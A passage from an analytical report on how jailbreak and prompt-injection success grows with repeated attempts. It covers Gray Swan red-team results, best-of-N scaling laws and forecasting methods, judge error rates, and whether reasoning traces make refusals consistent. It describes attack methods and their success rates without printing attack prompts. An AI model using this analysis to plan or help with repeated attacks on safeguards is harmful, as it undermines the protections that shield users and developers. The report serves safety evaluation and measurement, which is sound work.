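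Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some of Anthropic's filters switched on and the other models as their developers offer them to the public, so the comparison partly reflects differences between filters.

The same card describes a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for the models with reasoning on and without Anthropic's extra protection against prompt injection.

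| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | First attacker: scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Against Sonnet 5, the first attacker failed in 99.7% of its attempts but still succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios. With the same number of attempts, the stronger attacker succeeded in 36. The success rate at N attempts therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, and a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

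The row for Fable 5.1 mostly reflects the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a cybersecurity filter passed most of the test's requests to it. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they will attack and repeated attempts may get them detected.

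Success rates also depend on the setting. In a separate test, agents used a computer through its graphical interface, and Gray Swan's tool optimized its attacks directly against the 14 scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts, each in a different scenario. VentureBeat reported the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The attack never succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but with a graphical interface it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

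It is hard to tell from these numbers how much models have improved. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. Fable 5.1's 0.7% in ten attempts comes from a newer benchmark that uses different attacks. Anthropic also reports results on the newer benchmark only for models that the contestants had not targeted, since attacks tailored to a model work better against it.

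Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an internal attacker it calls "Best-of-N", which had 100 attempts per environment. Despite the shared name, this attacker tries and combines techniques already known to work, so its results aren't comparable with those of random surface changes either.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score. Its later results for GPT-5.6, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, are also averages over attempts. For hidden instructions, they range from 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version.

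An earlier public contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute has the same limitation. Gray Swan reported that people broke the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1,613 conversations, or 1.47% of the total, but this percentage doesn't show how many different targets they reached. Attackers can reach many targets even when their average success rate is low. The first attacker succeeded in only 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but those successes covered 27 of the 40 scenarios.

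## How a small chance per attempt grows with repetition

Take again the request for a song's full lyrics, with a p of 0.01. Someone who keeps asking gets nothing only if every attempt fails. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of getting the lyrics at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. It passes one half at the 69th attempt. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off as it nears 100%. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, falling to 37% of its previous value with each further hundred attempts.

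A lower chance of success per attempt, p, slows this growth without changing the shape of the curve. For a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts, which is 300 when p is 0.01 and 3,000 when it is 0.001. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed for any p above zero.

### When attempts are linked or p changes

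The formula still holds if the attacker makes a new random change to the wording for every attempt, with p as the average chance of success across all the altered versions. It fails if the attacker keeps sending the same altered version.

In the earlier example, one altered version in 500 has a p of 0.4 and the others have a p of 1 in 10,000, for an average of about 0.0009. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with a new version each time succeeds 36% of the time, as the formula predicts. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 500 times succeeds only 5% of the time, because that version is usually one with a p of 1 in 10,000. Marco Biroli proves in *Escaping Alignment* that, for a given number of attempts, repeating a version never gives a higher chance of success than drawing a new one each time, however p varies between versions.

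The formula also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it need not describe attackers who adapt. If p_i is the chance at attempt i, given that the earlier ones failed, the general version is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

An attacker who learns from refusals can raise p, in which case the simple formula underestimates the chance of success. But p can also fall. If it starts at 0.01 and each refusal multiplies it by 0.99, as might happen when the attacker keeps asking within one conversation, even unlimited attempts have only a 63% chance of producing an answer. Blocking the account after 100 attempts at a constant p of 0.01 also limits the attacker to a 63% chance.

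### Why a test set gives way more slowly than a single request

ASR@N, the success rate for a whole test set, averages the formula over requests that may have very different values of p.

| Attempts | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

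For the request with a p of 0.01, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% after 10 attempts to almost 100% after 1,000. The average over the set rises much more gradually, because the easy request's chance is already high after a few attempts and the hardest one's is still low after 1,000.

The average p of the three requests is 7%. A tester who put that average into the formula would predict a success rate of 99.9% after 100 attempts, but the true rate is 55%. Using the average p for repeated attempts always overestimates the success rate when p differs between requests.

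Real targets can be just as unequally vulnerable. The first attacker made 200 attempts at each of Gray Swan's 40 coding scenarios on Claude Opus 5 and succeeded at least once in 27 of them. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in at least 39.

### Where the power law comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rates of most of the models they attacked followed a simple pattern, called a power law:

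$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the attack. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests the model has not yet answered. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves that share. For a single request with p = 0.01, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 37% to less than one in 20,000.

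Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential decay for each request can add up to a power law for the set. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p, which means how thickly they are spread there. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law above holds for large N if and only if

$$f(p)\approx\frac{a}{\Gamma(b)}\,p^{\,b-1}\quad\text{as } p\to 0$$

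where Γ is the gamma function, which only sets the scale here. The exponent b therefore depends entirely on the requests that the model almost never answers.

After N attempts, the unanswered requests are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. The density above implies that the share of requests with a p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. Substituting 1/N for x gives a share proportional to N^(−b), which is the power law. If b is 1, the values of p are spread evenly near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the unanswered share to a tenth. If b is below 1, the values are concentrated near zero, and the unanswered share falls more slowly.

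This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 experiment, where its success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the set contained no requests with a p close enough to zero to slow the rise.

They also plotted the results for individual requests and found the expected exponential decay. This may be a weak check for the jailbreaking data, because each attack stopped at its first success, and one success per request gives little information about the shape of a curve.

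The theorem is hard to apply in practice because it depends on values of p too small to measure. A request that fails 10,000 times might have a p of 0.00005 or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead choose a family of curves for f(p) and fit it to the measured success rates, treating requests that were never answered as having a p somewhere below the measurable limit. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the success rates. On real data, the two methods agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems.

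### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the same idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(p)\propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

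Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so α plays the same role as b in the power law. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Feng and colleagues' preferred estimate then needs only α and the success rate already measured at n attempts:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

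Suppose that 50% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unanswered share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 20% of requests unanswered, so the predicted success rate is 80%. At 10,000 attempts, the predicted rate is 92%.

The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts, compared with 1,800 if α were 0.8. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows more slowly when α is small, although they describe a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk.

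The tests of SABER covered 159 HarmBench requests, three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve individual results.

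The paper compares this with an error of 12.04 points for a simpler method, which puts each request's measured success rate straight into the repetition formula. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this method sets p to zero and predicts that it will never succeed, although its true p could easily be 0.01. So when half of the requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, the method predicts a success rate of about 50% at 1,000 attempts too. This is a weak baseline, because any method that allows for further successes would probably do better.

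SABER also tends to underestimate the risk, since nine of its twelve predictions were too low. Its largest error was for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted a success rate of 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6% according to one judge's labels.

Even a rough forecast of growth is useful when comparing attacks, because the attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse over many. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds specially generated text to the request had a higher success rate on the first attempt than random text changes, but random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other attack on 75%, according to the same judge.

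### An exponent that keeps rising

Feng and colleagues chose the Beta distribution largely because it makes the mathematics easy, although they also checked that it fits their data. Biroli starts instead from what might happen in a single attempt. The model borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers and sets the probability of a harmful reply at

$$p=e^{-c-v/T}$$

Here c is how firmly the language model refuses the request in any version, v is an additional barrier that varies randomly between altered versions, and T is the temperature. If c is 2 and v is 3, p is 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.03% at 0.5. Raising the temperature reduces the effect of v but not of c. Biroli fitted this model of p to replies at a temperature of 1 and used it to predict the results at four other temperatures. Its errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a version in which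 temperature affects both barriers.

The model also separates two budgets that a single N would mix together. The attacker creates N altered versions of a request and draws M replies to each. All M replies to one version fail with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging that over versions gives the chance that a random version fails completely, and raising the average to the power N gives the chance that the whole attack on the request fails:

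$$\text{ASR@}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-p)^M\rangle_{\text{versions}}\big]^N\Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

The angle brackets stand for averages. Five numbers per language model are enough to calculate the result for any combination of N and M. They are the typical size of each of the two barriers, how much each varies between requests, and how closely the two are related.

Biroli's model implies that the logarithm of a request's average p roughly follows a bell curve, which makes extremely resistant requests rarer than they would be under a Beta distribution. The unanswered share therefore falls faster and faster, and the exponent b rises with N instead of staying fixed as it would in a power law.

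Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B support this prediction. Biroli tried 10,000 versions of each of 400 requests and calculated the exponent at different points along the curve. With Granite Guardian, the study's main judge, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the share of requests still unanswered at the first value and cut it almost eightfold at the second. With a stricter judge, the exponent also rose, from 0.13 to 0.65.

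A rising exponent would also explain why most of SABER's predictions were too low. Biroli compared the two approaches on two Qwen models, fitting both to results from 100 versions per request and predicting the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 versions. Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta distribution by a factor of 1.6 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. With the stricter judge, Biroli's model did even better.

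To reach that accuracy, Biroli's model used 30,000 replies per request, 300 for each of the 100 versions, while SABER is designed to work with 100 replies. All the language models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which someone using a commercial service can't do. Biroli repeated part of the work on one model with random changes to the text instead, and the same kind of curve fitted.

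SABER's error of a few points is probably acceptable for predictions up to ten times the number of attempts tested. Beyond that, a fixed exponent is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

### Whether the late exponential rise is real

A different departure from the power law appears in the work of Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They sampled repeated replies to harmful requests, first unchanged and then with text that a search algorithm had optimized to get past the model's refusals. Without the optimized text, the results followed a power law. With it, the failures of some models fell much faster, in a pattern that multiplies the power law by an exponential:

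$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Their explanation depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a p as close to zero as you like, μ is zero and only the power law remains. But an attack may be strong enough to lift every request above some minimum p. In that case

$$\mu=-\ln(1-p_{\min})$$

If the minimum p is 0.01, for example, the unanswered share is at most 0.99^N, which is under 1% after 500 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the pattern depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training.

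Biroli suspects that the exponential part of the curve comes from the test set being finite. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have been answered, that request alone determines the curve. In the set of three requests above, the unanswered share after 10,000 attempts comes almost entirely from the request with a p of 0.0001. The share then falls exponentially, from 12% at 10,000 attempts to 0.0015% at 100,000. A larger set would probably have included a harder request, and the curve would have kept falling slowly for longer.

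To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential fall began later in larger subsets, as it should if the size of the set is responsible.

This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, which came from random noise. It doesn't rule out a real minimum p under an optimized attack, and Biroli claims only that the earlier results are consistent with the effect of a finite set. Running the same optimized attack on larger and larger test sets could test this. If the exponential fall always began at about the same number of attempts, the minimum would be real.

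Which explanation is right matters little to an attacker with a fixed list of requests, because repeated attempts on that list succeed at the same rate either way. It does matter to a developer who wants to apply the results to untested requests, because if the effect comes from the test set, the exponential fall does not predict how those requests would behave.

### Forecasting rare failures before release

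A best-of-N curve depends in the long run on the requests with the smallest p. A developer preparing to release a model often has the opposite concern. Users will send millions of different queries, most of them only once, and a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The chance of at least one such answer among n queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance that a model complies with at least one of many harmful queries can be high even if it is unlikely to comply with any particular one. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. More often, a few queries with an unusually high chance of success account for much of the risk, and a test of a thousand queries may not include any of them.

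*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* offers a way to estimate the highest p in a large set of queries from a small sample. The method measures p for each query in the sample, keeps the ten highest values, and converts each to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The developer fits a line to the ten scores and extends it. As an invented example, suppose the highest p is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 among 10,000 and about 3.4 among 100,000. The highest p among 100,000 queries would therefore be about 1 in 2,400.

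The researchers tested this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written questions for each. Measuring p by sampling replies would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

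Across all the sample sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating less often is safer, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model too soon.

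In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would have a p above 0.5.

These forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the ones in the sample. The method suits ordinary use better than a determined attack, because attackers change their queries in response to what the model does. The researchers also extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the sample size, and popular services receive far more queries than that.

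### How a judge's mistakes add up

All of these curves rely on a judge, and repetition magnifies the judge's mistakes too. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability f, the chance of at least one false flag among K harmless replies is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

Suppose the chance p of a harmful answer on each attempt is 0.0001, and the judge's false positive rate f is 0.001. The chance of a flag on any one attempt is then about 0.0011, eleven times p. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the judge has flagged at least one answer is 67%, but the chance that the model has given a harmful answer is only 10%.

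Missed harmful replies distort the curve much less than false flags do. A judge that misses 16% of harmful replies makes p look 16% smaller, so the attack appears to need about a fifth more attempts. False flags set a minimum on the measured p, so the attack will eventually appear to succeed on every request, even those the model never answers.

Error rates on difficult replies are far higher than one in a thousand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen combination of judges flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. With an f of 0.379, ten safe replies would produce at least one false flag 99% of the time. A best-of-N test should have a much lower f, since most of its replies are plain refusals. The benchmark's replies include coded text and fiction, which trained human raters also find hard to judge.

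Biroli hand-checked two judges, Granite Guardian and a stricter model trained to label replies to HarmBench requests. Both had labelled the same four million replies from Qwen2.5-3B. Biroli read 500 of these without seeing the judges' labels, and counted a reply as harmful if it gave even part of what the request asked for. The last column leaves out 37 replies that Biroli was unsure about.

| Verdict | Number of replies | Harmful on reading |
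|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only the HarmBench judge | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither judge flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

Weighted by group size, 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench judge's. But the HarmBench judge caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

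Granite's false flags had a large effect on the results for the hardest requests, where it flagged about 1.4% of replies, nearly all of them wrongly. At that rate, a request that the model never answers would appear to succeed within 100 attempts 76% of the time, and within 300 attempts 99% of the time. Granite flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 replies to each of the 400 requests. The HarmBench judge flagged no replies to 5 of the requests, and 39 requests had no reply that both judges flagged.

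The false flags also affect the dispute over the exponential rise. With Granite's labels, the exponential fall in unanswered requests on this model began after about 110 attempts. With the HarmBench judge's labels, it had not begun by 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's model predicts that it begins at around 20,000. The early exponential fall in the Granite data therefore mostly reflects how often Granite flags harmless replies.

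The bottom row of the table suggests that the judges also make the opposite error and miss harmful replies. If 3% of the replies that neither judge flagged were harmful, the judges missed around 120,000 harmful replies, about four times as many as they found between them. That estimate is based on three replies, so the true number could be much smaller or larger. Even so, a strict judge may not give the true success rate.

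Best-of-N attacks are especially prone to inflated success rates, because the judge scores many replies and can get any of them wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of about 6,600 human-labelled replies to several kinds of attack. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. The audit also found that four widely used judges did little better than chance, but the human labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged. The finding therefore applies only to difficult cases and doesn't show that judges fail to recognise ordinary refusals.

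The correction may also be too severe, because it multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that are correct, as if each success depended on a single flagged reply. The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 14% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies to the same request have a 78% chance of including at least one harmful reply.

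But the errors are not independent if a judge keeps misclassifying the same kind of reply to the same request. On the 20 hardest requests in Biroli's check, only about 2% of the flags that came from Granite alone were correct. Ten such flags would include at least one harmful reply 18% of the time, so someone has to read the replies to requests like these.

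## Whether reasoning before answering makes decisions more consistent

If a reasoning model gives the teacher the second verse with probability p = 0.3, this is an average over all the reasoning traces it might have written before answering. Some traces may lead it to give the verse almost every time, and others almost never.

### Variance between traces and within a trace

Let p_j be the probability of an answer once the model has written trace j, so that p is the average of p_j over traces. If an answer counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of the decision is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

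$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_j\big[p_j(1-p_j)\big]}_{\text{within a trace}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_j(p_j)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

Suppose three in ten of a model's traces always lead to the verse and the other seven never do. Every p_j is then 0 or 1, so the trace determines the decision and all of the variance, 0.21, lies between traces. In a second model, every p_j is 0.3 because the trace makes no difference, and the same variance of 0.21 lies entirely within traces.

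The first model looks decisive because its trace reads like an argument for its decision, and a tester who has it answer again from the same trace gets the same decision every time. But the teacher gets a new trace with every attempt. With either model, two attempts disagree 42% of the time, because the disagreement rate depends only on p. The formula for repeated attempts also depends only on p, so where the variance lies neither helps nor hurts an attacker who resamples.

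### Five traces and five answers from each

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in four open models. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline requests for this analysis, because some models refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five answers from each trace, at a temperature of 0.6. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

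| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the standard deviation for the two DeepSeek models. The standard deviation fell by 38% for Qwen3-8B and by 93% for GPT-OSS-20B, which varied little to begin with because it refused most of the requests.

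The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the trace, because the third column uses up to 25 answers per request and the last column only five per trace. If a model answers a request 4% of the time whatever trace it writes, the standard deviation would average 0.15 over sets of 25 answers but only 0.075 over sets of five, since most sets of five would contain only refusals. For a request with a p of one half, the average would be only about 12% lower over sets of five. The smaller sets may therefore explain part of the halving in the DeepSeek models, but the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

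One borderline request was for phrases or actions that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, which someone might want to know in order to avoid them. GPT-OSS-20B wrote five reasoning traces for it. Two led to a full answer in all ten samples, and the other three led to a refusal in all ten.

### When the first sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the decision forms. For each of two models, they drew 32 requests whose scores varied a lot overall but hardly at all once the trace was fixed. They cut each trace after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times from each cut.

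In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation collapsed within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the length of the reasoning trace.

To test whether the first sentence was the cause, the researchers forced the DeepSeek model to begin with a particular sentence and sampled 15 completions. They report results for six requests. The nine sentences that described someone else as asking for the content all led to average scores of 0.07 or less. Sentences that treated the task as the model's own problem led to scores from 0.18 to 0.99, and changing a few words could move the score by 0.4. For a request to write insulting comments about a classmate, an opening of the first kind led to a score of 0.00 and one of the second kind to 0.99.

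The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned to reason by imitating traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up the same associations from it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation can produce text that reads like deliberation but doesn't function as deliberation. GPT-OSS-20B learned partly through rewards, and its developer trained it to reason about a safety policy, which might explain why its decisions form later. But it is also more than twice the size of the DeepSeek model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

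These requests were chosen because the model's decision on them depends on its reasoning trace. They show that a single sampled sentence can determine whether the model refuses, but not how often this happens.

### Predicting the decision before the trace begins

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome is largely predictable before the model writes any visible reasoning.

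Their predictor is a probe, a simple statistical model that takes as input the hidden state at the first token of the trace. They trained it on requests whose outcome they knew and tested it on others. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen answer, so guessing would give 0.5. A similar probe given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing. The signal appears mostly at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

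A second experiment measured how much the final answer can still vary partway through a reasoning trace. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from every cut. Even at the 20% mark, two answers from the same cut disagreed no more than about 11% of the time on average. They conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the direction set by the opening.

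That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the measurement, which compares each answer only with others from the same cut. If every trace leaned towards answering at first and reliably switched to refusing halfway through, the answers at each cut would still agree.

A third experiment tested whether apparent changes of mind in a reasoning trace affect the decision. Three frontier models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards an answer, towards a refusal, or neither. Only 15% to 34% of traces, depending on the model, swung from one side to the other. For each swing, the team sampled 100 responses from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the decision, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. A trace can therefore read like a change of mind when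 the decision has not changed. Of the swings that made a significant difference, 87% to 98% moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so a minority of the swings reflect real deliberation.

### How both findings can be true

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare traces from the same request, while Ri and colleagues use their probe to compare different requests. Most of the variation in a mixed test set is between requests, because models nearly always refuse some and nearly always answer others.

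A probe can predict a model's decisions well even when many of them depend on chance. Suppose a model always refuses 40% of the requests in a set, always answers another 40%, and decides the remaining 20% by a coin toss during the trace. A probe that scored each request by its exact p, without information about the coin tosses, would have an AUROC of 0.98. An AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 is therefore consistent with a fifth of the requests depending entirely on which trace the model samples.

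The experiment with cut traces doesn't conflict with the first-sentence result either. The first sentence usually falls within the first 20% of a trace, so the model had often already sampled the sentence that mattered before Ri and colleagues made their first cut. They found that little variance remains after the opening, as one would expect if the variance comes from differences between openings.

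The two studies also used different requests. Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The first-sentence experiment used only requests with a split outcome. This difference probably explains the one apparent disagreement about a model that both teams tested, GPT-OSS-20B. Its decision settled gradually on the 32 selected requests but early on average over Ri and colleagues' full set, where the decision on most requests was already settled.

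The results suggest that the prompt determines most decisions, the opening of the reasoning trace determines many of the rest, and later reasoning determines a few. All of the evidence comes from open models with at most 20 billion parameters.

### What counts as a reduction and what as a shift

If reasoning raises p, the probability that the model answers a request, from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the decision falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 50% to 18%. The model is more consistent, but a developer could have got the same result by training it to answer more often, without any reasoning.

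Suppose ten requests each have a p of 0.5 without reasoning, and the policy, read carefully, permits five of them and forbids the other five.

| With reasoning | Attempts answered | Two attempts disagree | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p stays at 0.5 for all ten | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| p rises to 0.9 for all ten | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| p is 0.9 for the permitted five and 0.1 for the forbidden five | 50% | 18% | 10% |

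The middle row shows a shift. The model has changed its threshold for refusing, so it makes fewer mistakes on permitted requests but more on forbidden ones. The bottom row shows a reduction, because decisions have become more predictable and errors have fallen in both groups. The flip rate is 18% in both rows, so it does not distinguish a shift from a reduction.

To show that reasoning makes decisions more consistent, a tester needs both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, with many samples of each. Decisions must flip less often on both kinds, and errors must not rise on either. If harmful answers fall but over-refusals rise, or the reverse, the model has shifted toward refusing or toward answering, regardless of the flip rate.

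For many borderline requests, nobody can say with confidence which decision is right. A tester can still check whether the model has begun to treat requests differently from one another. Let p_i be the compliance rate for request i and p̄ the average over requests. The ratio

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

is 1 if every request has the same p, and 0 if each request always gets the same decision. In the middle row it stays at 1, although flips have become rarer. In the bottom row it falls to 0.36. The ratio needs a mixed set, because it says nothing useful when the right decision is the same for every request.

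Reasoning could in principle produce a real reduction in inconsistency. If the model drafted its decision five times independently in the trace and took the majority, a p of 0.3 would fall to 0.16 and a p of 0.7 would rise to 0.84, moving both further from 0.5. A p of exactly 0.5 would not change. But if the first sentence of the trace determines the rest, the drafts are not independent and this calculation does not apply.

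### Turning reasoning on

Ri and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning, using 32 replies per request in each mode. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, the change was a shift by the test above, because no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to answer more of both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

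Majority decisions are a coarse measure. If reasoning lowered the probability of compliance, p, from 0.45 to 0.05, the model would still refuse most of the time, but the chance that two attempts disagree would drop from about 50% to about 10%. The team also tried more generous measures, counting any movement in the right direction and averaging the size of the movements. Phi-4-Reasoning did slightly better on these, but the overall finding did not change.

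In the appendix to their paper, the researchers tested whether the amount of reasoning matters. They cut reasoning traces short at various points and, in other runs, blocked the token that ends the trace so that the model had to keep going. As traces grew towards their natural length, three of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B again complied less. Forcing the models past their natural stopping point changed little. A model that has already reached a conclusion may just restate it, so this experiment doesn't show what a model trained to reason for longer would do.

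On newer commercial models, reasoning seems to change average refusal rates very little. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and the rate of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The largest change was in how Qwen3-32B refused. With reasoning on, it gave fewer bare refusals (8.9% of the total, down from 18.3%) and more that appealed to ethics. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which looked at refusals to help with research tasks, found no clear pattern by reasoning mode. With reasoning on, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused more often for some stated research motives and less often for others.

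To see whether reasoning makes individual decisions more consistent, a tester would need to collect data like Larsen's at several levels of reasoning effort. No one appears to have published refusal flip rates broken down this way.

### Consistency by effort in everyday dilemmas

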